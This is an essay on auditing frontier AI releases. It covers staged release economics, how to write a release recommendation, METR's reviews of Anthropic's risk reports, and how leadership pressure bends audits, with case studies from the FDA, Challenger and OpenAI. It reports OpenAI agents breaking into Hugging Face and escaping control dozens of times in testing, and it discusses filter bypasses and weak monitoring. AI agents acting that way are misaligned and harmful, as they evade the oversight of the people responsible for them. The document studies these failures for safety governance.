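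The arrangement gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally good tool. It also lets the company change one group's access without changing the other's. However, the public version still has the dangerous abilities in its weights, so anyone who defeats its filters gets something close to Mythos without applying for it. Vetting also favours large institutions that can easily prove who they are, though a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model just as much.

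Anthropic appears to have concluded that its filters against misuse were not good enough for its next models. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters improved. Vetted users can still be given access. The pause came three weeks after Anthropic released version 5.2, its newest model, so the company had less to lose by waiting than it would have had in October. How much it loses will become clear only if a competitor launches something better before the filters are ready. Unless outsiders know how good the filters have to be, they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met its condition or gave up waiting.

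In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate applies only to the training delay. A release pause can protect the public from a particular model even if it doesn't slow the field.

### Expected costs in the invented example

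The chief technology officer in the example wants to compare the options in dollars. The team assumes a 10% chance that the model still has a serious weakness, which would cost $500 million under a full release. The expected cost of each option is its certain cost plus the chance of the weakness multiplied by the loss the weakness would cause under that option.

A full release costs nothing extra but carries a 10% chance of a $500 million loss, so its expected cost is $50 million. A limited release costs $8 million in lost sales and extra work, and cuts the loss from a weakness by 95%, to $25 million. Its expected cost is $8 million plus 10% of $25 million, or $10.5 million. A ten-day delay costs $20 million and lets the auditors catch 80% of weaknesses in time for engineers to repair them. The chance of an unrepaired weakness falls to 2%, so the expected cost is $20 million plus 2% of $500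 million, or $30 million.

Since the 10% is a guess, the officer should check how the answer changes with different values. If *p* is the chance of a weakness, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 500*p* for a full release, 8 + 25*p* for a limited one and 20 + 100*p* for a delay.

| Chance of a serious weakness | Full release | Limited release | Ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $8.25 million | $21 million |
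| 2% | $10 million | $8.5 million | $22 million |
| 5% | $25 million | $9.25 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $10.5 million | $30 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $15.5 million | $50 million |

A delay beats a full release when the probability *p* is above 5%, because 500*p* is then greater than 20 + 100*p*. A limited release beats a full release when *p* is above 8/475, or about 1.7%. It also beats a delay at every value of *p*, because it costs less upfront and leaves a smaller expected loss.

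That comparison is unfair to the delay, because only the delay ends with the model open to everyone. Suppose instead that the company runs the limited release for ten days, completes the same tests during that time, and then opens the model to everyone. Adding the $10 million for weaknesses that the tests miss brings the total to $20.5 million, still below $30 million.

The assumption that a limited release cuts the loss to 5% is plausible for unauthorised actions if the company admits 5% of the traffic, or 50,000 tasks a day. After 600 clean runs, the agent might then overstep up to 250 times a day, compared with 5,000 under a full release. The assumption is less plausible for cyber attacks, because an attacker who can get past the safeguards needs only one account. If the limited release left more than 44% of the loss in place, it would cost more than the delay. The officer should therefore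 work out the loss separately for each risk, and admit users only if the restrictions deal with both.

### Where these sums mislead

The 10% chance of a serious weakness is the team's guess, not a measurement. If a product manager argues it down to 1.5%, full release becomes the cheapest option, and no test result can refute either figure. Past experience would not help much. Even if the true chance were 10% per launch, 20 comparable launches would all pass without a serious weakness 12% of the time.

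It is better to ask for each estimate separately, before anyone sees the totals, and then to ask the auditors whether they think the chance of a serious weakness is below about 1.7%. A full release has the lowest expected loss only if it is. With two of the three bars unmet, the auditors would say no, and nobody would have to defend the 10% estimate to reach that answer.

The $500 million estimate applies only if the company can switch the model off once the weakness comes to light. If it had published the weights, the harm would continue, and the loss might be $2.5 billion. Delay would then be better than full release if the probability of that loss were above 1%, and a limited release would no longer be possible. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of delay, which is that the company can still publish the weights next month, when it knows more, whereas it can't undo publication.

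The calculation can also leave out most of the damage, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected loss to society is $500 million. But a company that would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion has an expected loss of only $20 million, the same as the cost of the delay. If it accurately calculated only its own interest, it would find release and delay about equally good, despite the much larger expected loss to society.

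For catastrophes, the result depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a probability of one in 100,000 gives an expected loss of $10 million, which would favor launching on time. A probability of one in 1,000 gives an expected loss of $1 billion, which would favor waiting. No ten-day audit could distinguish between these probabilities. Measuring the harm in dollars also suggests that enough revenue could make up for mass deaths.

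Defenders of such calculations reasonably argue that the trade-off exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that a delay also has victims, such as a hospital that an attacker breaks into because its defenders lacked the model. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people dispute them. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't justify letting it decide everything. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses whether safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm before any launch, and a high price for the model has no bearing on that assessment. A company can do the same by first requiring every option to pass a bar on catastrophic harm, then using expected costs only to choose among those that pass.

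In the example, the auditors have found no route to a catastrophe, the model stays on the company's servers, and the rules already exclude an ordinary full release, so the company can use the calculations to help it choose between a limited release and a delay. By those calculations, a limited release is better while the auditors finish their tests. The company would open the model to vetted business customers who account for 5% of the expected traffic, block all security work, and require a person to approve every payment. If the engineers cannot block security work without severely impairing ordinary programming, the company will have to allow some of it, and delay may become the better choice.

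## Writing the recommendation

The chief technology officer in the invented example needs a one-page summary of the audit to decide from, because nobody in that position has time to read ten days of test records. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, for example, thezvi quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic about 100 pages on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The full records should still be available to the officer for checking.

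### What goes on the page

The page should contain:

- The recommendation, in the first sentence.
- Each acceptance bar, marked as met, missed or not tested, with the measured result next to the required one.
- The worst credible outcome if the company follows the recommendation, including who would be harmed and how often.
- How confident the auditors are, and why.
- Conditions specific enough for somebody to check.
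- Any dissent, with the reason for it.
- What more time would show, and how much time that would take.

The recommendation needs a separate "not tested" label because people tend to assume that a missing result would have matched their expectations. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. The survey was also too small to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

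The same review shows why auditors should report their conclusion separately from the strength of the evidence. METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. An executive who heard only that METR agreed would have thought Anthropic's report was much stronger than it was.

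Confidence also depends on how much the auditors could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had read only Anthropic's internal report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An auditor inside a company can state such limits in a sentence, for example by noting that the team never saw the filter's source code.

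### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group up to two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of the automated tests and any observations that affect how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report should cover the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information.

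Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to describe the evidence about each model and the protections around it, assess the remaining risk from each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports must also include noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's protections differed from those described in the previous report.

| On the page | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
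| Recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group adds it after reading the reports | The executives decide what the report means for release |
| Result against each bar | Test scores and evidence on how well safeguards work | Whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold and meets the matching standard |
| Worst credible outcome | Ways that severe harm could happen | Remaining risk from each threat |
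| Confidence and its basis | Notable limitations of the information on safeguards | Reasoning and evidence, without a separate statement of confidence |
| Conditions | The group can propose different release conditions | Current protections and future plans |
| Dissent | Not listed | Internal feedback goes to the executives with the report |
| What more time would show | Not listed, though the group can ask for more tests | Not listed |

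The last row is the most important gap for a release decision, because an executive cannot judge whether a delay is worthwhile without knowing how the auditors would use the extra time. The other weak point at OpenAI is how it records dissent. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, but its framework doesn't require a record of members who disagreed, and the chair can settle a split.

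Anthropic's reports are more thorough than OpenAI's, but they aren't tied to individual launches, so they cannot replace a page about one release. OpenAI's reports relate more closely to the release decision. Either company could add the missing items in a few lines.

### How readers interpret "unlikely" and "low risk"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official and his colleagues took the phrase to mean much lower odds. After the official told him this, Kent asked the others who had approved the text what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement none of them had noticed when they agreed on the wording. Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative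 Probability* (1964).

Official bodies have since assigned probability ranges to such words, but the ranges differ. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0–33% in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 20–45% in US intelligence assessments, and about 25–35% in British ones. An auditor who uses one of these definitions could mislead a colleague who is used to another.

Words for rare events may be even more misleading. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, studied people taking drugs to lower cholesterol. About 0.04% of patients get inflammation of the pancreas as a side effect. Those who read that it was "rare" estimated their own risk at 18% on average, while those who read the percentage estimated it at 2.1%. The percentage made estimates much more accurate,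 but they were still far too high.

Defining probability terms in an appendix does not stop readers from misinterpreting them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that readers in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

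In the invented example, a full release has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a serious weakness is below about 1.7%. Almost every official definition of "unlikely" refers to probabilities far above that. Yet an officer who reads "a serious weakness is unlikely" the day before a launch may well take it as approval.

"Low risk" has the same fault and also combines probability with severity. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the risk went up, but the labels don't show whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic may have had no reliable number to give, but auditors in that position can still offer a range, call it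 a guess, and name the evidence that would change it.

### Colour-coded risk matrices

Many companies summarise risks in a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and colour the squares green, amber or red. The grid is quick to make and forces people to think about the two separately, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company's risk matrix has three bands for likelihood, divided at 1% and 10%, and three for damage, divided at $1 million and $100 million. A weakness with a 9% chance of causing $90 million in damage falls in the middle square and is amber. A weakness with an 11% chance of causing $2 million in damage falls in the same damage band but the next likelihood band, and is red. The expected loss is $8.1 million for the amber weakness and $220,000 for the red one, so engineers who follow the colours will start with the weakness whose expected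 loss is about 37 times smaller.

Two risks in the same square can differ even more. In this grid, expected losses in the middle square range from $10,000 to $10 million. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It also showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random if the more likely hazards tend to be less severe. AI releases often fit that pattern, since agents make many small mistakes and catastrophes are rare.

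Colours also hide how risks add up. Twenty independent weaknesses, each with a 0.9% chance of causing harm, could all be rated green, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 17%. A three-colour grid also has no way to mark a test that nobody ran. Auditors can use a matrix to sort a long list of findings, but the page for the decision-maker should give the numbers.

### Leaving out the effort or the threshold

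"No critical issues found" omits how long the testers looked. In the example, it is also false, because the red team found a critical bypass at hour 31. "No critical findings remain open" is accurate, but it omits that the testers spent only six hours checking the repair. "None found in six hours of retesting" includes the time spent, so the officer can compare it with the 40 hours that the company required.

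Published statements often report a result without describing the tests behind it. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for reporting only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its Llama 3.1 model. Readers can't tell from this whether Meta tested thoroughly and found little or did very little testing. Auditors should describe their tests and specify whether the safeguards were on.

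Whether a model is below a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded, and the wording can change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The same evidence could have put the models above the old one. The new definition may describe the danger better, but a reader comparing reports written under different definitions would need to see both.

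### METR and Anthropic on the pace of research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The threshold is reached if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year and automation of research could plausibly be the main cause. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

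*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, seen by METR, that was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

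In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. The two organisations' public reports therefore differed on how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

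Anthropic has a reasonable defence. 1.97 is below 2, and the company believed its central estimate was probably too high. The evidence was also very uncertain. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but its team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmark estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models, so newer evidence may explain part of the gap between the August and November descriptions.

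Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his statement.

METR has the better argument about the wording. With such wide uncertainty, nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" sounded more definite than the evidence allowed. Anthropic had written a more accurate sentence, but only in the private version. The company also had an interest in staying below the threshold, because once it is crossed, a heavily redacted Risk Report must have an outside review. Nothing shows that this affected the wording. Anthropic could have avoided suspicion by writing, "Our central estimate is just below 2,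 and we may already have passed it."

Readers could also easily have misunderstood Anthropic's next two statements. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. A recommendation should therefore give the date and specify which model or system each conclusion covers.

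It also matters what a speedup figure measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. These figures can differ because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait days for the training run.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but not from a company's own decider, so the auditors should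 cite the underlying record for each result on the page.

### The recommendation in the example

The lead auditor sends the chief technology officer this page, with the test records attached:

> We recommend against general release on the planned date. We support limited release to vetted business customers, capped at 5% of expected traffic, if engineers block the model from doing security work and a person approves every payment. The model missed the 0.1% bar for unauthorised actions. We saw none in 600 runs, but the rate could still be 0.5%, and meeting the bar takes about 3,000 clean runs. It also missed the bar for cyber safeguards, which is 40 hours of testing without a bypass. We found a bypass at hour 31, engineers patched it, and we found no other in six hours of retesting. It met the bar for critical findings, as none remains open. We completed 15 of 20 person-days of infrastructure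 checks, skipping those that matter least, and did not run the policy tests on this model. The worst credible outcome is 250 unauthorised actions a day, perhaps two or three of them serious, such as deleting customers' records. We are certain that the action and safeguard tests are incomplete, and customers' work may cause more failures than our tasks did. One tester would delay release because nobody has attacked the new block on security work. Eight more working days would complete the runs, the retest and the infrastructure checks, but not the policy tests.

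A less careful auditor could have written this from the same records:

> The model performed strongly in a rigorous ten-day audit. We found no unauthorised actions across 600 agent runs. Engineers promptly resolved the one critical cyber issue, and no critical issues remain. Infrastructure checks and existing policy results raised no significant concerns. Serious incidents are unlikely, and we rate the overall risk as low. We are comfortable with launch on the planned date, subject to continued monitoring.

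The second version leaves out the acceptance bars, though it contains no outright lie about the tests. The officer would not know that the model had missed two of the bars, or that the company's rules forbid an ordinary launch unless somebody formally accepts the risk. Six hundred clean runs sound like a lot to anyone who doesn't know that the bar requires about 3,000.

The word "resolved" leaves out the fact that the testers had only six hours to look for another way in. The "existing policy results" come from the previous model, which few readers would guess. The infrastructure checks that the auditors completed may have raised no concerns, but a quarter of the planned work was not done.

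The poor version also gives the officer nothing to check later. The company would have monitored the model anyway, so "continued monitoring" adds no condition. Before launch, an engineer can verify the first version's traffic cap, block on security work and approval of payments. If the tester's objection worries the officer, the company can have somebody try to get past the block first.

The auditors estimated two or three serious cases a day by assuming that one unauthorised action in 100 is serious. That fraction is a guess, which is why they wrote "perhaps". The officer could reasonably ask for a better estimate before agreeing.

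The lead auditor can test the page before sending it by giving it to a colleague who did not work on the audit. The colleague reads it once, puts it away, and writes down which bars the model failed to meet, what nobody tested and how often the agent might fail. If any answer is wrong, the auditor rewrites the line that covers it.

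## Keeping the judgement sound under pressure from leadership

The lead auditor in the invented example has recommended against general release on the planned date. The head of sales has already promised that date to customers, and the product manager's team has worked towards it for months. Leaders can get the recommendation changed without threatening anyone. They control the engineers' time, the auditors' access to the model and the choice of people for the next audit, and they can keep asking reasonable questions until a tired auditor gives a more convenient answer.

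### How pressure shows in the record

Pressure seldom produces a written order, but it changes an audit in ways that other people can look for afterwards.

| Change | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Tests cut short | Fewer runs or hours than planned, with no written reason |
| Findings downgraded | A severity rating falls although nobody has repaired or retested anything |
| Burden of proof reversed | Auditors have to show that the model is dangerous, when the bar required evidence that it was safe |
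| Exceptions that become normal | A request to launch despite a miss cites an earlier launch that went well |
| Auditors replaced or bypassed | A finding never reaches the decider, or a critical auditor loses access |

A lowered rating or an auditor's departure can have an innocent explanation. Somebody may have understood the weakness better, or the auditor may have found another job. A run of rating changes in the same direction is stronger evidence of pressure than any single change. If auditors were as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, ten changes in the last week would all be reductions only about once in 1,000 audits.

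Reversing the burden of proof does the most damage, because it can turn a failed test into a pass without changing any result. The example's bar requires 95% confidence that the agent oversteps in fewer than one task in 1,000, and 600 clean runs are too few to provide it. If the product manager instead asks the auditors to show with the same confidence that the rate is above that limit, they would need at least three failures in 600 runs. An agent that overstepped at five times the limit would produce fewer than three failures about 42% of the time, and the company would then launch it.

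Exceptions to the release criteria become normal because most of them turn out well. If each launch that fails to meet the criteria has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 59% chance that five in a row will cause none. If that happens, the company has five precedents, and the next auditor who objects will look overcautious.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees and worked to deadlines in return. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and left the deadline for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

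Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, collected the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After review deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a severe new warning. Relias Media's *News Briefs* lists the painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Rezulin among those approved at the deadline.

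These ratios are less precise than they look, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Even with a large ratio, most of the drugs are unaffected. If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5% of these drugs were withdrawn.

The FDA rejected the conclusion. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff later disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The pattern could also arise without haste, if reviewers finish easy cases early and take doubtful ones up to the deadline. But one would then expect doubtful cases among the late approvals too, and drugs approved after the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by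 Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and severe warnings. It is a fuller analysis but not an independent confirmation, because the lead author was the same.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn wanted the FDA to rely "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. An AI developer could do the same by hiring more auditors, though some tests, such as a long laboratory trial, take the same time no matter how many people work on them.

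The comparison with AI fails in several places. The FDA doesn't earn money from the drugs it approves, whereas an AI developer sets its own deadline and profits from the launch. Drug companies have mostly finished their trials before the FDA's review period starts, but AI auditors have to test during the review period. Both differences suggest that a deadline would do more harm in AI. But a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it within hours, while a dangerous drug may stay in use for years before anybody notices the pattern of deaths.

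### Financial auditors who sign off too early

Firms that audit company accounts give their staff a budget of hours for each task. An auditor who runs out can work unpaid overtime, ask for more hours and look slow, or mark the task as finished without finishing it, which accountants call premature sign-off.

Researchers have mostly studied how pressure affects audits by asking auditors, in confidence, what they have done. In Willett and Page's survey of newly qualified British accountants (1996), only 22% said they had never used irregular methods to speed up their testing. *A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit Quality Among Australian Auditors* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2003) found that 63% of respondents said they had at least sometimes done something that lowered an audit's quality, a category that also includes accepting weak explanations from a client. The true figures could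 be higher, because people may hide such conduct even in an anonymous survey, or lower, because auditors with a grievance about their hours may have been keener to reply.

*The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990) reports an experiment that measured performance directly instead of relying on self-reports. Staff auditors carried out the same inventory tests under different time limits. Those with less time worked more efficiently but less accurately. An executive who looks only at whether the auditors completed their tasks would miss the drop in accuracy.

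An AI company would have trouble faking 3,000 test runs, since the computers log each one. Skimming the records of those runs is much easier, and a log doesn't show whether a person read them carefully. The auditors in the example could plant known failures among the records to measure what their checkers miss, which would also catch checkers who have stopped reading.

Financial auditors have protections that AI auditors lack, including professional licences, legal duties and regulators who inspect their working papers. Many cut corners anyway, which is discouraging. But their work is more repetitive than AI testing, and a financial auditor who has seen nothing wrong in ten years of invoices may have more reason than an AI auditor to think that skipping a few checks is harmless.

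### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber rings in the rockets' joints from sealing. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest for any earlier launch. The forecast was far below this.

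NASA's managers attacked the evidence. One said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another complained that the eve of a launch was no time to invent new launch criteria. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. One of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice over its engineers' objections. Its senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the new recommendation, so his superior signed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

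One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said a flight review normally worked the other way round. Several other changes in the table also occurred. NASA had formally restricted launches after earlier damage to a seal, then waived the restriction for flight after flight. The officials who made the final decision never heard that the engineers had objected.

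The engineers also presented their case badly. They concentrated on the flights with ring damage, which seemed to occur in both warm and cold weather, and left out the flights without damage. Across all flights, the rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at higher temperatures. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Pressure determined how the company handled weak evidence, but better analysis might have made that pressure harder to apply.

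In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people on all sides had gradually come to regard damaged seals as acceptable, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She disputed the view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. If she is right, more honest executives would not have been enough, because somebody still had to compare the current standard with the original one.

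Unlike most AI releases, the Challenger launch could not be reversed once the engines had ignited. A company can switch off a hosted model, so the closest parallel is publishing a model's weights, which also cannot be recalled. The Challenger engineers also feared one physical fault, which warmer weather would have avoided. AI auditors seldom have a single quantity to watch, and a day's delay helps them only if they use it to test or repair something.

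### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

The best-documented case of staff warnings conflicting with a deadline at an AI company comes from OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had emailed executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full story, republished by DT Next, executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

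Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. In these remarks he disputed the general picture but didn't address the emails.

The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the employees are anonymous, but the newspaper's reporters saw messages in which staff raised the concerns. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in, which supports the substance of the warning. The employees had identified the right gap before the incident.

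Outsiders who reported flaws had similar trouble. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. The chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation sat in the official bug programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI fixed that flaw, but a company will miss warnings from people without friends inside if its reporting channel depends on such contacts.

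The warnings have since become part of a legal and political dispute. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

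Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes an earlier suit, in which Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who demanded more time. No court has tested either state's allegations.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in the autumn. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did so with GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after the Hugging Face incident. The emailed warnings came before that incident, so the two accounts may describe the company at different times.

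### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI looked for the source after a news site published details of Astra's design on 1 September. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that messages were set to disappear in some of the chats with Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the incident's records. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt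 denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and the researchers deny giving any to outsiders.

The researchers describe different reasons for their dismissals:

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
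| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to end her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the matter went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to the NPR story carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company's research leaders say they have never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI hasn't published details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

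Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employee can break a rule while doing work that leaders find inconvenient, and OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping the design of its models from competitors. But its explanations in Wang's case are hard to reconcile. She says the company cited her access to the email as the reason, while a spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access. The company could address some doubts without publishing private details by letting an independent lawyer examine the evidence and report whether it had treated other employees the same way for similar conduct.

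What the remaining staff believe matters more for future audits than who is right, because auditors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Wang fears employees will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak says former colleagues have told him as much. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but staff with such fears would be unlikely to voice them in public.

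*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November. The researchers' open letter also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, and *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, called those rules an important early test of the company. Under Anthropic's simple version, staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the architecture of its models. With such a list, employees can be open with an auditor without guessing where the limits are, and a company that dismisses someone for crossing them can show which limit was crossed.

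### AI models as release reviewers

AI models now do part of this work. AISI uses one to search test records for cheating, and METR's investigators handed much of the Hugging Face material to AI agents. A model has no career to protect, but pressure from leadership can still reach it, because whoever writes its instructions can tell it about the deadline and the cost of checking.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) studied whether models look at safety evidence when they don't have to. Tafveez put four models through 900 invented situations in fields such as health care and fraud detection, five times each. In each one, the model could launch a system at once or inspect the evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned nothing. The model lost between 0 and 60 points for inspecting,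 except in some versions where inspecting could trigger a review that might cancel the project.

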